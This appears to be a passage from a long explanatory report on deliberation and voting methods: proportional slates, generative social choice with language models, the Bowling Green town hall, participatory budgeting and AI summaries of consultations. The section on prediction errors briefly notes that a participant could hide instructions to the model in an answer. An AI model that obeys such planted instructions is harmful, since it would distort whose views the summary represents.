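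A slate with four statements for the 60 anti-car residents and one for the 40 drivers fails this test. Each statement has to represent 20 people, so the four anti-car statements need 80. At least 20 drivers are therefore assigned a proposal they dislike, when they would all prefer one of their own. A slate with three anti-car statements and two for drivers passes. The statement about litter bins can now represent only 20 people, however many residents like it.

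Ratings also help the five wheelchair users who want a ramp at the town hall. Four of them also approve of emptying the bins, so a rule based only on approvals could count them as represented by the statement about bins. If all five rate the ramp 6 and everything else 3 or lower, the balanced rule doesn't count them as represented by that statement. But five of 100 participants are only a twentieth of the group, so they have a claim to a statement only if the slate has at least twenty.

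### An audit of moderators' choices

Moderators who choose questions by hand often miss groups large enough to have a claim to representation. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 sessions of deliberative polls, in which participants discuss a policy in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts. Each session had between 48 and 293 participants, and a moderator had chosen 7 to 11 questions for the panel.

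The participants hadn't rated each other's questions, so the researchers estimated their interest from the text. They assumed that people care more about a question the more it resembles the one they proposed, and they measured resemblance with software that compares meanings. They then looked for the largest group whose members were all closer to the same unasked question than any of them was to any question the moderator asked. In six of the 12 sessions, that group was big enough to have a claim to a question. In the worst case, it was more than twice the necessary size.

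De and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to write slates that summarised the participants' questions. Its average slate was more representative than the moderator's in ten sessions, and the best of 100 generated slates was more representative in every session. Compared with the best possible selection of the participants' own questions, that best slate was better in three sessions, equal in three and worse in six, including the four largest. Participants' own questions are also easier to trust, because people can recognise their own words.

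All these comparisons depend on the assumption about similarity. A participant who asked what a reform would cost may have been more interested in someone else's question about fairness. Moderators may also have rejected popular questions that nobody on the panel could answer. De and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check their estimates with the participants.

### Generative social choice

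Fish and colleagues don't restrict the slate to statements that participants wrote. A language model can write a new statement that combines several people's views, but then nobody has voted on it, so the software also has to predict who would like it. For 100 residents and five places, generative social choice works like this:

1. Residents answer open questions in their own words and rate a few sample statements.
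2. In a generative query, a language model tries to write the statement whose twentieth-highest rating among the residents would be as high as possible. The statement should suit some group of twenty very well, even if the other eighty dislike it.
3. In a discriminative query, the model predicts from each resident's answers how they would rate the new statement. The algorithm matches the twenty residents with the highest predictions to that statement and removes them from the pool.
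4. The algorithm repeats the last two steps with the remaining 80 residents, then with 60, 40 and 20.

Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure always produces a balanced slate if the model answers both queries perfectly. Suppose twenty people would all rate some statement missing from the slate 5 or higher, and all rate their matched statements below 5. All twenty were still in the pool at the start of the round in which the first of them left, so a perfect model would have found a statement that at least twenty people in the pool rated 5 or higher. The algorithm removes the twenty people who like the new statement most, so everyone who left in that round, including that first person, rated their matched statement at least 5, which contradicts the assumption. The proof covers every possible statement, including those nobody has thought of.

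There is no proof that a real model answers the queries well, so the researchers tested GPT-4o. They had 100 people rate five sample statements on a scale from 0 to 6, hid one rating at a time and asked the model to predict it. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

The generative query is harder to test because nobody knows what the best possible statement would be. GPT-4o wrote good statements for a given group but was poor at working out who belonged together, so the researchers used clustering software to form the groups. In trials with random groups of four, GPT-4o predicted that participants would rate its statement above one by another member 74.5 per cent of the time, but this comparison did not use participants' actual ratings.

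Another difficulty is that a prompt can't hold the views of a million people. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query can cover at most an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. That case is contrived, because it requires a huge supply of statements that each please one arbitrary set of people and nobody else. If opinions are more orderly, a random sample in each round is enough. The sample doesn't have to grow with the population, but it does have to grow with the number of statements on the slate. Under their bound, doubling that number multiplies the sample by at least sixteen.

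### The abortion survey

The researchers tried the whole procedure on opinions about abortion in August 2024. They recruited 100 US residents through Prolific, matched to the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. The participants spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey, and the software turned their answers into five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The last expressed discomfort with abortion but said it should be legal in cases of special hardship.

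A second group of 100 people, recruited in the same way, then rated how well each statement captured their view. The researchers matched twenty people to each statement to maximize the average rating. They did the same with a comparison slate that GPT-4o had written from the same answers in response to a single prompt.

| | Algorithm's slate | Single-prompt slate |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" represented (6) | 54 | 50 |
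| "Excellently" represented (5) | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" represented (below 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group found with a shared complaint (20 would break the rule) | 5 | 9 |

Of the 100 people, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. That is impressive, since they had no part in producing the statements. But each person needed to like only one of the five statements, which covered most of the familiar positions, and the researchers matched people to statements after seeing the ratings. The single prompt reached 78 under the same conditions, so the six-person lead is better evidence for the algorithm, though it could be partly luck.

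The check for shared complaints also compared each slate only with the five statements on the other, so it couldn't rule out a statement on neither slate that twenty people would have preferred. Abortion is an unusually favourable subject, because many people have thought about it for years and can explain their position at length. Residents who typed two lines about bus timetables would give the model much less information about their views.

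### Word budgets and imperfect answers

In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) drop the assumption that the model is perfect and prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's answers get worse. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, and the model's statements can fall one point short of the rating it was aiming for, win only 80 per cent of the supporters they could have had, and use only three-quarters of the allowed length. The guarantee then covers groups of 34 people instead of 20, and only if they all prefer an alternative by more than three points, which is very little protection on a seven-point scale. This bound describes the worst case, though, and slates in the researchers' simulations did much better.

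The follow-up also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget. Every participant controls an equal share of the words, and a group can pool its shares to include a statement. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the nine get nine-tenths of the text. With 100 residents and 160 words, the five wheelchair users control eight words, enough for "Build a wheelchair ramp at the town hall". They no longer need a slate of twenty statements to be represented, but their statement has to fit within those eight words.

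Boehmer and colleagues built this method into a program called PROSE and tested it on four small datasets. Three contained 80 patient reviews each, two sets about a birth control drug and one about an obesity drug. The fourth contained comments by 41 people in an older Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, not the 2025 town hall. GPT-4o rated each person's matched statement from 1 to 6 on their behalf, using a different prompt from the one inside PROSE. The researchers did not ask the patients or residents what they thought of the results.

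On the Bowling Green data, PROSE averaged 3.54, compared with 3.06 for a single prompt that included everyone's comments. A version based on the original idea of five statements of any length averaged 2.76, even though its slates were two to three times as long as the word budget. PROSE had the highest average on all four datasets, and 14 of its 16 leads over rival methods were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

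These scores are weaker evidence than the abortion survey because the same model wrote the statements and judged them. The results on the obesity reviews also suggest caution about the judge, since a prompt containing none of the reviews scored 3.15 while a prompt containing all of them scored 2.75. PROSE produced fewer breaches of proportionality than its rivals, but the researchers looked for breaches only among statements that PROSE had generated and could already have selected.

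### Comparisons with Polis and with popularity

In his MIT thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) ran a randomised controlled trial with a nationally representative sample to compare three ways of reducing a discussion to a few comments. The first was Polis's existing summary, based on its opinion groups. The second used an algorithm from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and aimed to portray all perspectives. The third drew on argumentation theory and aimed to avoid comments that contradict each other within a perspective.

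Participants consistently thought that the social-choice summary represented their concerns better than Polis's did. The trial measured people's own experience, so it provides support for proportional methods that a mathematical score can't. It doesn't show whether officials would understand the dispute better from that summary, and Polis's groups may still be more useful to someone who needs to know who disagrees with whom. Venkat says that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it is ready for real use.

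Such comparisons are rare, according to *It Takes Three to Converse*. A later one found a similar result, although it calculated representation from votes instead of asking people how they felt. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) applied several selection rules to Americans' answers about the right to protest, collected on Remesh. On the two most divisive questions, selecting the most approved answers left at least as many people unrepresented as selecting at random. Popular answers tend to have the same supporters, so adding another to the list represents few additional people.

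Bridging, which here meant ranking answers by their approval rate in the political group that liked them least, did better than popularity but usually worse than the proportional rules. The proportional rules' advantage was clearest on slates of two or three answers. On somewhat longer slates, a rule that chose answers with very different supporters could beat some of the proportional rules. No method was best on every measure. Answers on proportional slates generally had about as much cross-party support as the most popular answers, so representing minorities didn't mean giving up common ground.

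Remesh had predicted most of the votes in these data, so Hafid and colleagues repeated the analysis on a virtual British citizens' assembly in which every vote was real. They found the same pattern.

### Wrong predictions and small groups

A prediction error can leave someone unrepresented. If the software overestimates how much Chloe likes a statement about parking, it matches her to that statement, removes her from the pool, and chooses later statements without considering her views. The average error was 0.93 points, but errors could be much larger for people who write very little or hold unusual opinions. Fish and colleagues warn that models may be biased against certain groups and viewpoints. A participant could also hide instructions to the model in an answer. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o and probably predict better, but their accuracy would need to be tested for each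 new subject and population.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the generated slate together with statements written by other participants, and the convener would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a breach of the balanced rule. With hundreds of statements, however, votes would again be incomplete, so the convener would probably have to test the slate against a shortlist. The abortion survey suggests an easier check, which is to show the slate to a new random sample.

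Even perfect predictions don't help a group that is too small. A slate of five statements guarantees nothing to a group of 19 people in 100, and a slate of ten guarantees nothing to a group of nine. The slate's length therefore determines which minorities are guaranteed representation, so the convener should set it before seeing any votes. Random sampling can also leave a group too small. If 5 per cent of a town's residents use wheelchairs, a random sample of 100 will include fewer than five of them 44 per cent of the time, which is too few even for a slate of twenty. People who agree with nobody are guaranteed nothing at any practical length. A separate conversation with wheelchair users would serve them better than a longer slate, and the convener can publish its results next to the main list.

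### Slates that don't decide anything

The abortion slate gives a legislator a fair picture of what Americans think, but not a decision about what the law should be. Three of its statements contradict a fourth, partly because Fish and colleagues want each statement to express a whole viewpoint. They do so because a slate about separate aspects of the issue would fill up with vague, inoffensive sentences. Conveners who need a single text to sign or a list of projects to fund have to use other methods, such as drafting a joint statement or applying a proportional spending rule.

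Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should be kept out of formal decisions, including when they are used for generative social choice. They note that summarising, taken to its limit, becomes a decision procedure that turns many inputs into one output. A slate that includes opposing views is less open to this objection than a single consensus text, since somebody still has to choose between those views, but the objection applies again if officials treat the slate as a vote.

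In a town of 100 people split 52 to 48, a slate of five statements can give three to either side and still satisfy the balanced rule. If the minority gets three, only 12 members of the majority are assigned a statement they dislike, which is too few to claim another one for their side. A councillor who only counted the statements on each side could then wrongly conclude that the minority view had won.

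## Ranking priorities when not everything can be done

Bowling Green's online town hall ended with 2,370 ideas that at least 80 per cent of voters supported. No local government could carry out that many, and the votes gave officials little help in choosing among them.

The city is in Warren County, which had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025 and expects 233,000 by 2050. According to the county's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), more than 40 local leaders met in 2023 to imagine the area at twice its size. About 100 volunteers later formed eight groups on subjects such as housing, tourism and public health. To hear from other residents, the county opened a Polis conversation called What Could BG Be? and asked what they wanted to see over the next 25 years.

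The town hall ran for 33 days, from 14 February to 17 March 2025. According to the public report, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes. They submitted 3,940 ideas, according to the National Association of Counties article *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*. Albergotti's figure of 4,000 participants may actually be the number of ideas. The average participant voted 131 times, about four times as often as in a typical Polis conversation, and the average idea received 263 votes.

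Participants numbered only about a nineteenth of the county's population. Volunteers had sought them out in soup kitchens, at flea markets and in the queue at the driving licence office. But the county stored no demographic data on them, so nobody can weight the results or check who was missing.

Sensemaker, Jigsaw's summarising software, sorted the ideas into topics. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that 2,370 ideas, six in ten of those submitted, were popular. Some of the most popular were to find new uses for empty shops, to get more restaurants on the north side, and to bring in more medical specialists so that patients needn't drive an hour to Nashville.

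Agreeing with one idea doesn't limit a resident's other votes, so a resident could support all 2,370. Approval rates are also a weak guide to priorities. With 263 votes, a rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about five points even if the voters are a random sample, and the rate doesn't show how much anyone cares. The number of ideas on a topic doesn't show that either. Residents wrote 330 about entertainment venues and activities and 153 about all of healthcare, perhaps because a new kind of venue is easier to think of than a new kind of clinic.

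### What the county did with the list

The volunteer groups considered the results along with their own discussions and wrote recommendations. InnoEngine, the local consultancy that ran the project, condensed these with guidance from a steering committee. On 30 April 2026, the county's governing body received a plan with nine "priority initiatives".

Each initiative combines several projects. The seventh includes riverfront development, more live music venues, a place on Kentucky's Bourbon Trail, a larger convention centre and hotel, a children's museum and an indoor sports complex. The plan's overview gives no costs for any of the nine initiatives. The ninth is to make five-year plans with milestones after one and three years, which postpones many of the choices.

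Doug Gorman, the county's elected chief executive, told NACo that the county can't implement every idea. It is going ahead with redeveloping the riverfront and is exploring an amphitheatre there. According to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, over 80 per cent of the feedback on the redevelopment was positive. The county had already held numerous planning sessions about the riverfront before anyone voted, so the votes may have strengthened the case for the project but didn't put it on the agenda.

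Planners have since re-sorted the votes into the categories of the county's next comprehensive plan, which guides land use. Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced meetings and surveys on draft goals from August to the end of the year. Planners expect to finish the plan by the end of 2027.

### Making people choose

One remedy is to have people choose between pairs of ideas, as on All Our Ideas. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning such choices into a ranking, gives each idea a positive strength *s* and assumes that

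chance that idea *i* beats idea *j* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose new sidewalks have a strength of 3, a clinic 2 and an outdoor stage 1. Sidewalks beat the clinic 60 per cent of the time, and the clinic beats the stage 67 per cent of the time. The model predicts that sidewalks would beat the stage 75 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. All Our Ideas fits a close relative of this model.

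If each of Bowling Green's million votes had been a choice between two ideas, the average idea would have appeared in about 525 comparisons. The county could therefore have produced a rough ranking with the same number of clicks, although comparing two ideas takes longer than judging one.

A convener can also give each person ten points to divide among the ideas, a format called cumulative voting. This lets people show how strongly they feel, but it also tempts them to exaggerate. Suppose a resident wants the clinic three times as much as the stage. If each additional point helps as much as the last, they get the best result by putting all ten on the clinic, and their interest in the stage doesn't appear on the ballot.

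Quadratic voting discourages this by making each additional vote on the same idea more expensive:

cost in credits = (number of votes)²

One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9 and ten cost 100. With 90 credits, the same resident does best to cast nine votes for the clinic (81 credits) and three for the stage (9 credits), which matches the three-to-one strength of their preferences. This assumes that every vote has the same chance of affecting the result. When everyone starts with the same number of credits, the votes show only how each person's own concerns compare. They can't show that one resident is desperate for a clinic while another cares little about anything on the list, because both have 90 credits to spend.

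The formula also rewards people who coordinate their votes. Suppose one resident cares only about the clinic, another only about the stage, and each has 100 credits. Voting alone, each can cast ten votes for their favourite. If they agree to cast seven votes each on both ideas, each spends 98 credits and both ideas get 14 votes. Fake accounts make this much worse, because someone with ten accounts can cast one vote from each and use only 10 credits in total, while an honest resident needs 100 credits to cast ten votes.

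### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose 100 residents rank the same three ideas from best to worst.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Sidewalks | Clinic | Stage |
| 35 | Clinic | Stage | Sidewalks |
| 25 | Stage | Sidewalks | Clinic |

Sidewalks beat the clinic by 65 to 35, the clinic beats the stage by 75 to 25, and the stage beats sidewalks by 60 to 40. Whichever idea the county puts first, a majority prefers a different one, even though each of the 100 individual rankings in the table is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785.

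Voting rules handle the cycle in different ways. The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so the clinic wins with 110 points, ahead of sidewalks with 105 and the stage with 85. The Bradley–Terry model would produce the same order if every pair came up equally often. The model cannot represent a cycle because it places all the ideas on one scale.

The Schulze method, which the drafting platform LiquidFeedback uses, ranks options by comparing chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest win. Sidewalks beat the clinic directly with 65 votes. The clinic has a chain back to sidewalks, because it beats the stage with 75 votes and the stage beats sidewalks with 60, but that chain has a strength of only 60, so sidewalks rank higher. Comparing the other pairs the same way gives the order sidewalks, clinic, stage. In effect, the method discards the narrowest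 of the three majorities.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule escapes this kind of trouble entirely. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, who may each rank the options in any order. In its standard form, Arrow's theorem states that no rule can turn every possible combination of their rankings into one complete collective ranking without cycles and also meet all of these conditions:

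- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Reasonable rules usually break the second condition. The Borda count ranks the clinic above sidewalks, but if the county drops the stage from the ballot, sidewalks beat the clinic by 65 to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. The Schulze method has the same weakness. It ranks sidewalks above the stage, but dropping the clinic reverses that order. A convener who decides which ideas reach the final ballot can therefore change the order of the others, perhaps without meaning to.

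The theorem doesn't show that cycles are common or that all rules are equally bad. Majority cycles can't occur if all the options lie along one line, such as from the lowest tax to the highest, and each person prefers options closer to their own position. Sidewalks, a clinic and a stage don't lie along such a line. The theorem also doesn't cover approvals and scores, because they contain information that rankings lack. If people's scores stay fixed, removing the stage can't change which of the other two has the higher average, but people often adjust their scores to whatever else is on the list. A council choosing what to fund may need only a set of projects it can afford, rather than a complete ranking.

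### Giving every voter a share of the money

Participatory budgeting lets residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes first. If the next project costs more than the money left, the City of Kraków skips it and funds the next most popular one it can afford.

The method of equal shares instead gives each voter an equal share of the budget, which can pay only for projects that voter voted for. AGH University's *Success of Polish and Swiss scientists* describes each purchase as a collection among the project's supporters. The method applies proportionality to money, as slates apply it to places on a list.

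Suppose 100 people vote on a budget of 100,000.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Picking by votes | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside path | 50,000 | 60 people | Funded | Funded |
| Boat landing | 50,000 | The same 60 | Funded | Not funded |
| Mobile clinic | 40,000 | The other 40 | Not funded | Funded |
| Money left | | | 0 | 10,000 |

Choosing projects by vote count spends the whole budget on the path and the landing, which the same 60 people support. Under equal shares, each of the 100 voters starts with 1,000. The path and the landing tie for the most votes, and the tie-break favours the path. Its 60 supporters pay about 833 each and keep about 167 each, or 10,000 in total, which is too little for the landing. The other 40 voters still have 1,000 each, or 40,000 in total, which is exactly what the clinic costs.

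Once people have spent different amounts, their votes stop counting equally. A supporter who can pay only half of their share of the next project counts as half a vote for it, so projects backed by groups that haven't yet won anything move up the order.

The rule can leave money unspent, as it does here. A common fix is to raise everyone's notional balance in small steps and rerun the calculation, stopping before the winning projects cost more than the real budget. That changes nothing in this example, because the 60 would need 1,667 each to buy the landing as well, and the three projects together would cost 140,000, which is over the budget.

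Equal shares can grant fewer wishes in total. Picking by votes grants 120, two for each of 60 people, while equal shares grants 100. Everyone gets something under equal shares, but the 60 can reasonably complain that they lost the landing to a project with fewer votes and that the council still has 10,000 unspent. A large project can also fail even when a majority supports it. Under the basic rule, 55 supporters of a bridge that costs 60,000 have only 55,000 to spend.

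### Results from real budgets

Wieliczka, a Polish town near Kraków, was the first to use the method of equal shares, in April 2023. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes a vote by 6,586 people on 64 ecological projects, with a budget of one million złoty and a limit of 100,000 per project. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, from the method's own website, reports that equal shares left far fewer voters with no influence than choosing projects by vote count would have, and that the south of the municipality wasn't left out.

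The organisers of some losing projects were harder to console. One project had nearly enough support, but its supporters had spent almost all their money on more popular projects before it was considered. Its organisers couldn't have learned that from the vote totals.

Aarau in Switzerland followed in June 2023, with 50,000 francs and 33 proposed projects. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, reports that 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people voted, each dividing ten points among at least three projects. Equal shares funded 17 projects, while picking by votes would have funded seven from the same ballots. Equal shares dropped the third and sixth most popular projects, which were expensive, and added twelve cheaper ones. By Pournaras's calculation, the larger set satisfied the preferences of 75 per cent of citizens instead of 50. *Designing Digital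 Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports that every district got some of the money, which would not have happened if projects had been picked by votes.

The comparison of 17 with seven somewhat overstates the rule's own effect. Residents knew about equal shares when they wrote their proposals, so they had good reason to keep them cheap. The average proposal took up a 48.4 per cent smaller share of the budget than is typical in elections that pick by votes. Under the usual rule, Aarau's residents might have proposed and voted for different things.

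After the vote, 26 per cent more people preferred the new methods and 44 per cent more found them fairer. These results are encouraging, but only 808 people answered the later survey, compared with 3,593 before the vote, and Pournaras is a committed advocate who worked on the research.

Researchers have also recalculated past votes under different rules. Nelissen's *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) used 35 of the city's budgets and found that equal shares did better on every measure of fairness studied but slightly reduced total satisfaction. *Participatory Budgeting* (2023), by Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, found that cities with a proportional rule often don't need to divide the budget by district beforehand, and that voters would gain overall from dropping the division. However, *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024)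 shows that equal shares is likely to leave some of the four most popular projects unfunded. All these recalculations use ballots cast under other rules, so they don't capture how people might vote differently under the new ones.

Other places have adopted the method, including Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland. The sums remain small. Aarau's 17 winning projects cost less than 3,000 francs each on average, so they offer little evidence of how the method would handle a convention centre. Pournaras suggests funding large projects in stages, as a city could do with a network of bike lanes. Staged funding is less suitable for a bridge, which can't be used until it is finished.

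### Equal shares with AI stand-ins

In *Generative AI voting* (2024; published in *EPJ Data Science* in 2025), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras used the Aarau data to test what happens when language models fill in ballots for people who don't vote. They gave models such as GPT-4o mini a description of each voter, including their politics and the kinds of project they favoured, and the models then voted in several formats. They also simulated voters in three US presidential elections.

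The stand-ins matched real voters well in the presidential elections, which offered two options, but poorly in Aarau's harder vote. On the study's measure of this match, they scored 84.5 per cent in the presidential elections, 5.7 per cent in Aarau's actual vote and 28 per cent in a survey held before it. They were also less consistent than people when the same voter filled in different types of ballot, with preferences that were 71 to 76 per cent consistent, compared with 97 per cent for people.

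Even so, the collective results matched much better than the individual ballots. Under equal shares and another proportional rule, the match averaged about 70 per cent, 31.6 per cent higher than under picking by votes. The advantage fell to 22.8 per cent when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners. This corrected for the extra matches that choosing more projects produces by chance, since 17 projects picked at random from 33 would include about half of the real winners and seven would include only about a fifth.

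The researchers conclude that fair voting rules protect against AI errors. They explain that cheap projects need very little support to win under equal shares, so these projects tend to win regardless of who votes. In a simulation where 80 per cent of Aarau's voters stayed away, 84 per cent of the winning projects stayed the same. This stability limits the effect of a model's bad guesses, but it can also keep real differences between voters and non-voters from affecting the result.

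In a further test, stand-ins replaced up to 94 of the 126 least engaged people in a group of 252. They restored up to 50 per cent more of the lost match than stand-ins for randomly chosen people did. The sample is small, and 50 per cent is the best case. The models are also much weaker than today's, so the poor individual scores may be out of date, but the explanation for the stable results doesn't depend on which model casts the votes.

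### Tactics, duplicates and missing prices

Any of these methods can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this is unavoidable for rules that pick a single winner from rankings without using chance, as long as at least three options can win and no one voter always decides the result.

In Aarau, people had to give points to at least three projects, so they couldn't give all ten to one. They could still split them 8, 1 and 1, but Pournaras reports that few did.

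Under equal shares, voters may also be tempted to let others pay. In the example, ten of the 60 could withhold their votes from both the path and the landing. The remaining 50 would still buy one of them, paying 1,000 each, and the ten would keep 10,000 for a project of their own. If an eleventh person did the same, the basic rule could fund neither. Voters who don't know how others will vote therefore risk losing both projects, which gives a convener a good reason not to publish running totals.

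Duplicate ideas cause different problems under each method. If everyone has one vote and the 60 people who want a riverside path divide evenly between two versions, a sports hall with 40 supporters wins. With approvals, the 60 can support both versions, which may then take the top two places. Quadratic voting encourages duplicates, because 98 credits buy seven votes for each of two versions, 14 in all, while 100 credits buy only ten for one. The Schulze method handles duplicates best, because if everyone ranks the two versions next to each other, adding the second can't change whether the sports hall wins.

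Under equal shares, duplicate proposals with the same supporters compete for the same money, so the second usually fails. But if each version has its own 30 supporters, each group has 30,000 and neither can afford a path that costs 50,000. A convener should merge such proposals before the vote and ask the proposers to approve the wording, because someone who neither walks nor cycles there may not see how a path for walkers differs from one for cyclists.

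Equal shares also needs a cost estimate for each project, and the estimates affect which projects win. If the riverside path really costs 70,000, its 60 supporters can't afford it, but an optimistic estimate of 50,000 would get it selected in place of another project. Someone other than the proposer needs to check the estimates.

Bowling Green's ideas came without prices. "Redevelop the riverfront" could mean a few benches or a district of restaurants, and a resident who approved of it may have had only the benches in mind. Some goals, such as reducing loneliness, can't be priced until someone turns them into a programme. The county could price a few dozen of the popular ideas, including a cheap and an expensive version of the riverfront, and ask a random sample of residents to spend a fixed sum on them. Even residents who approve of all 2,370 ideas would then have to leave most of them out.

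## Summarising thousands of free-text answers with language models

A vote on a short statement only needs counting, but a person or a program has to read a free-text answer before it can count towards anything. In 2019 the French government held a national consultation called the Grand Débat, and its online platform gathered 1.9 million submissions, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. At 20 seconds per submission, one person working full-time would need about six years to read them all once. The OECD, citing a publication from six years after the consultation, reports that software called Arlequin AI analysed and clustered the submissions.

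British departments have published much fuller accounts of their tools. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for other departments.

### From answers to a summary

Suppose the council asks residents what should change in the town centre, and one writes: "I use a wheelchair. If you close Market Street, my taxi can't get to the pharmacy. Later buses would be great though." A typical pipeline has six steps.

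1. Software splits the answer into separate claims, here one about the taxi and one about buses. Some tools skip this step and let a single answer carry several labels.
2. A language model reads the answers in batches, proposes topics for each batch and merges the lists. The convener can also supply the topics.
3. The model goes through all the answers again and labels each one with the topics it mentions.
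4. Software counts the labels.
5. The model writes a paragraph on each topic and condenses the paragraphs into an overview.
6. Software links each sentence of the summary to the answers behind it.

The Incubator's tool, Consult, covers the second, third and fourth steps. *Consult*, a transparency record from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), describes how the tool worked in May 2025. A model first sorted the answers by whether they agreed with the government's proposal and looked for topics in each group separately. It then merged duplicates, reworded the topics so they didn't favour either side, and gave a reason for every label. Officials now edit the list of topics before labelling starts, and they write the report themselves.

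Sensemaker, the Jigsaw tool that sorted Bowling Green's ideas, also writes the summary. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* covers version 1.0.0, which finds up to five themes in each subtopic from the text alone. It selects examples of common ground and disagreement by votes alone, ignoring statements with fewer than 20. Citations in that part of the summary let readers check the original statements and their vote counts. Processing 1,000 statements cost less than a dollar in April 2025.

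A hurried official may read only the opening of such a report. One of Sensemaker's two opening sections covers just the five subtopics with the most statements. The other covers every subtopic but doesn't draw on the sections about agreement and disagreement. *cosla sensemaking tools* describes a newer version that extracts quotes and scores them on attributes such as reasoning and curiosity to find "high-quality contributions". That may make the report more readable, but it could leave out practical complaints such as "my taxi can't get to the pharmacy", which shows little reasoning or curiosity.

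### Grouping similar texts or reading them directly

Before language models could do this work, software usually grouped answers by similarity. It converted each answer into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm grouped the answers whose numbers were close. Someone then had to work out what the answers in each group had in common. The wheelchair user's answer would end up in the group about buses or the group about taxis, but not both, unless the software had split it first.

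The Incubator tried BERTopic, a tool of this kind, before it built Consult. Users often couldn't understand the topics and had no easy way to impose their own. It was also hard to give one answer several labels or to tell the software what the consultation was about. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that having language models read the answers directly worked at least as well as the combinations of language models and clustering that its team tested.

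Clustering is still useful for finding answers that don't resemble any others, which a language model summarising the main topics is likely to omit. Polis, which clusters people by their votes, didn't use language models as of mid-2026, according to *Computing Consensus*, although its developers were experimenting with them.

### Do the labels match what people would choose?

Evaluators usually compare a tool's labels with a human reader's. Recall is the share of the human's labels that the tool also chose, and precision is the share of the tool's labels that the human also chose. The F1 score combines them:

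F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a human gives the wheelchair user's answer two labels, "disabled access" and "buses", and the tool chooses only "buses", the tool's precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

The scores depend heavily on whether the human saw the tool's labels first. The Department for Transport tested its tool, CAT, both ways. The Incubator had officials correct Consult's labels in a consultation on disability benefits. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports the result of a similar exercise on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures.

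| Test | Did people start from the tool's output? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, finding topics | No | 75% of the human topics |
| CAT, finding topics | Yes | 90% of the final topics |
| CAT, labelling answers | No | F1 0.75 |
| CAT, labelling answers | Yes | F1 0.93 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | F1 0.82 |
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | F1 0.76 |

The tool's influence on the reviewers probably explains some of the difference between the two CAT settings, but not all of it, because the settings used different consultations and the model improved in between. A reviewer who sees a plausible set of ticked boxes has to find a reason to change them, and the median reviewer of Consult's labels spent 19 seconds on each answer.

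The Incubator for AI emphasises weak evidence that Consult is as good as a person: it agreed with reviewers (0.82) more than two reviewers agreed with each other (0.71). All the reviewers began with Consult's labels, and when two people each make a few changes to the same document, their versions usually differ more from each other than from the original. An earlier, smaller test avoided this problem by having two policy advisers assign labels themselves. Judged against a senior colleague's labels, the advisers' labels matched 70 to 73 per cent of the time and the AI's matched 62 per cent of the time. That test used GPT-4o, which newer models surpassed long ago.

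The two human advisers also made mistakes in 29 of 1,200 cases, by skipping answers, putting labels in the wrong place or misapplying the method. The Department for Transport says human teams sometimes analyse only a sample of the answers in very large consultations.

### What the summaries leave out

A summary can leave someone out even if every answer is labelled correctly. Reber (2025) observes in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that researchers know much better how to judge a translation than a summary of a political debate.

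*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tried to measure how well language models' summaries represent people's opinions. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions written by Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five language models produced 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

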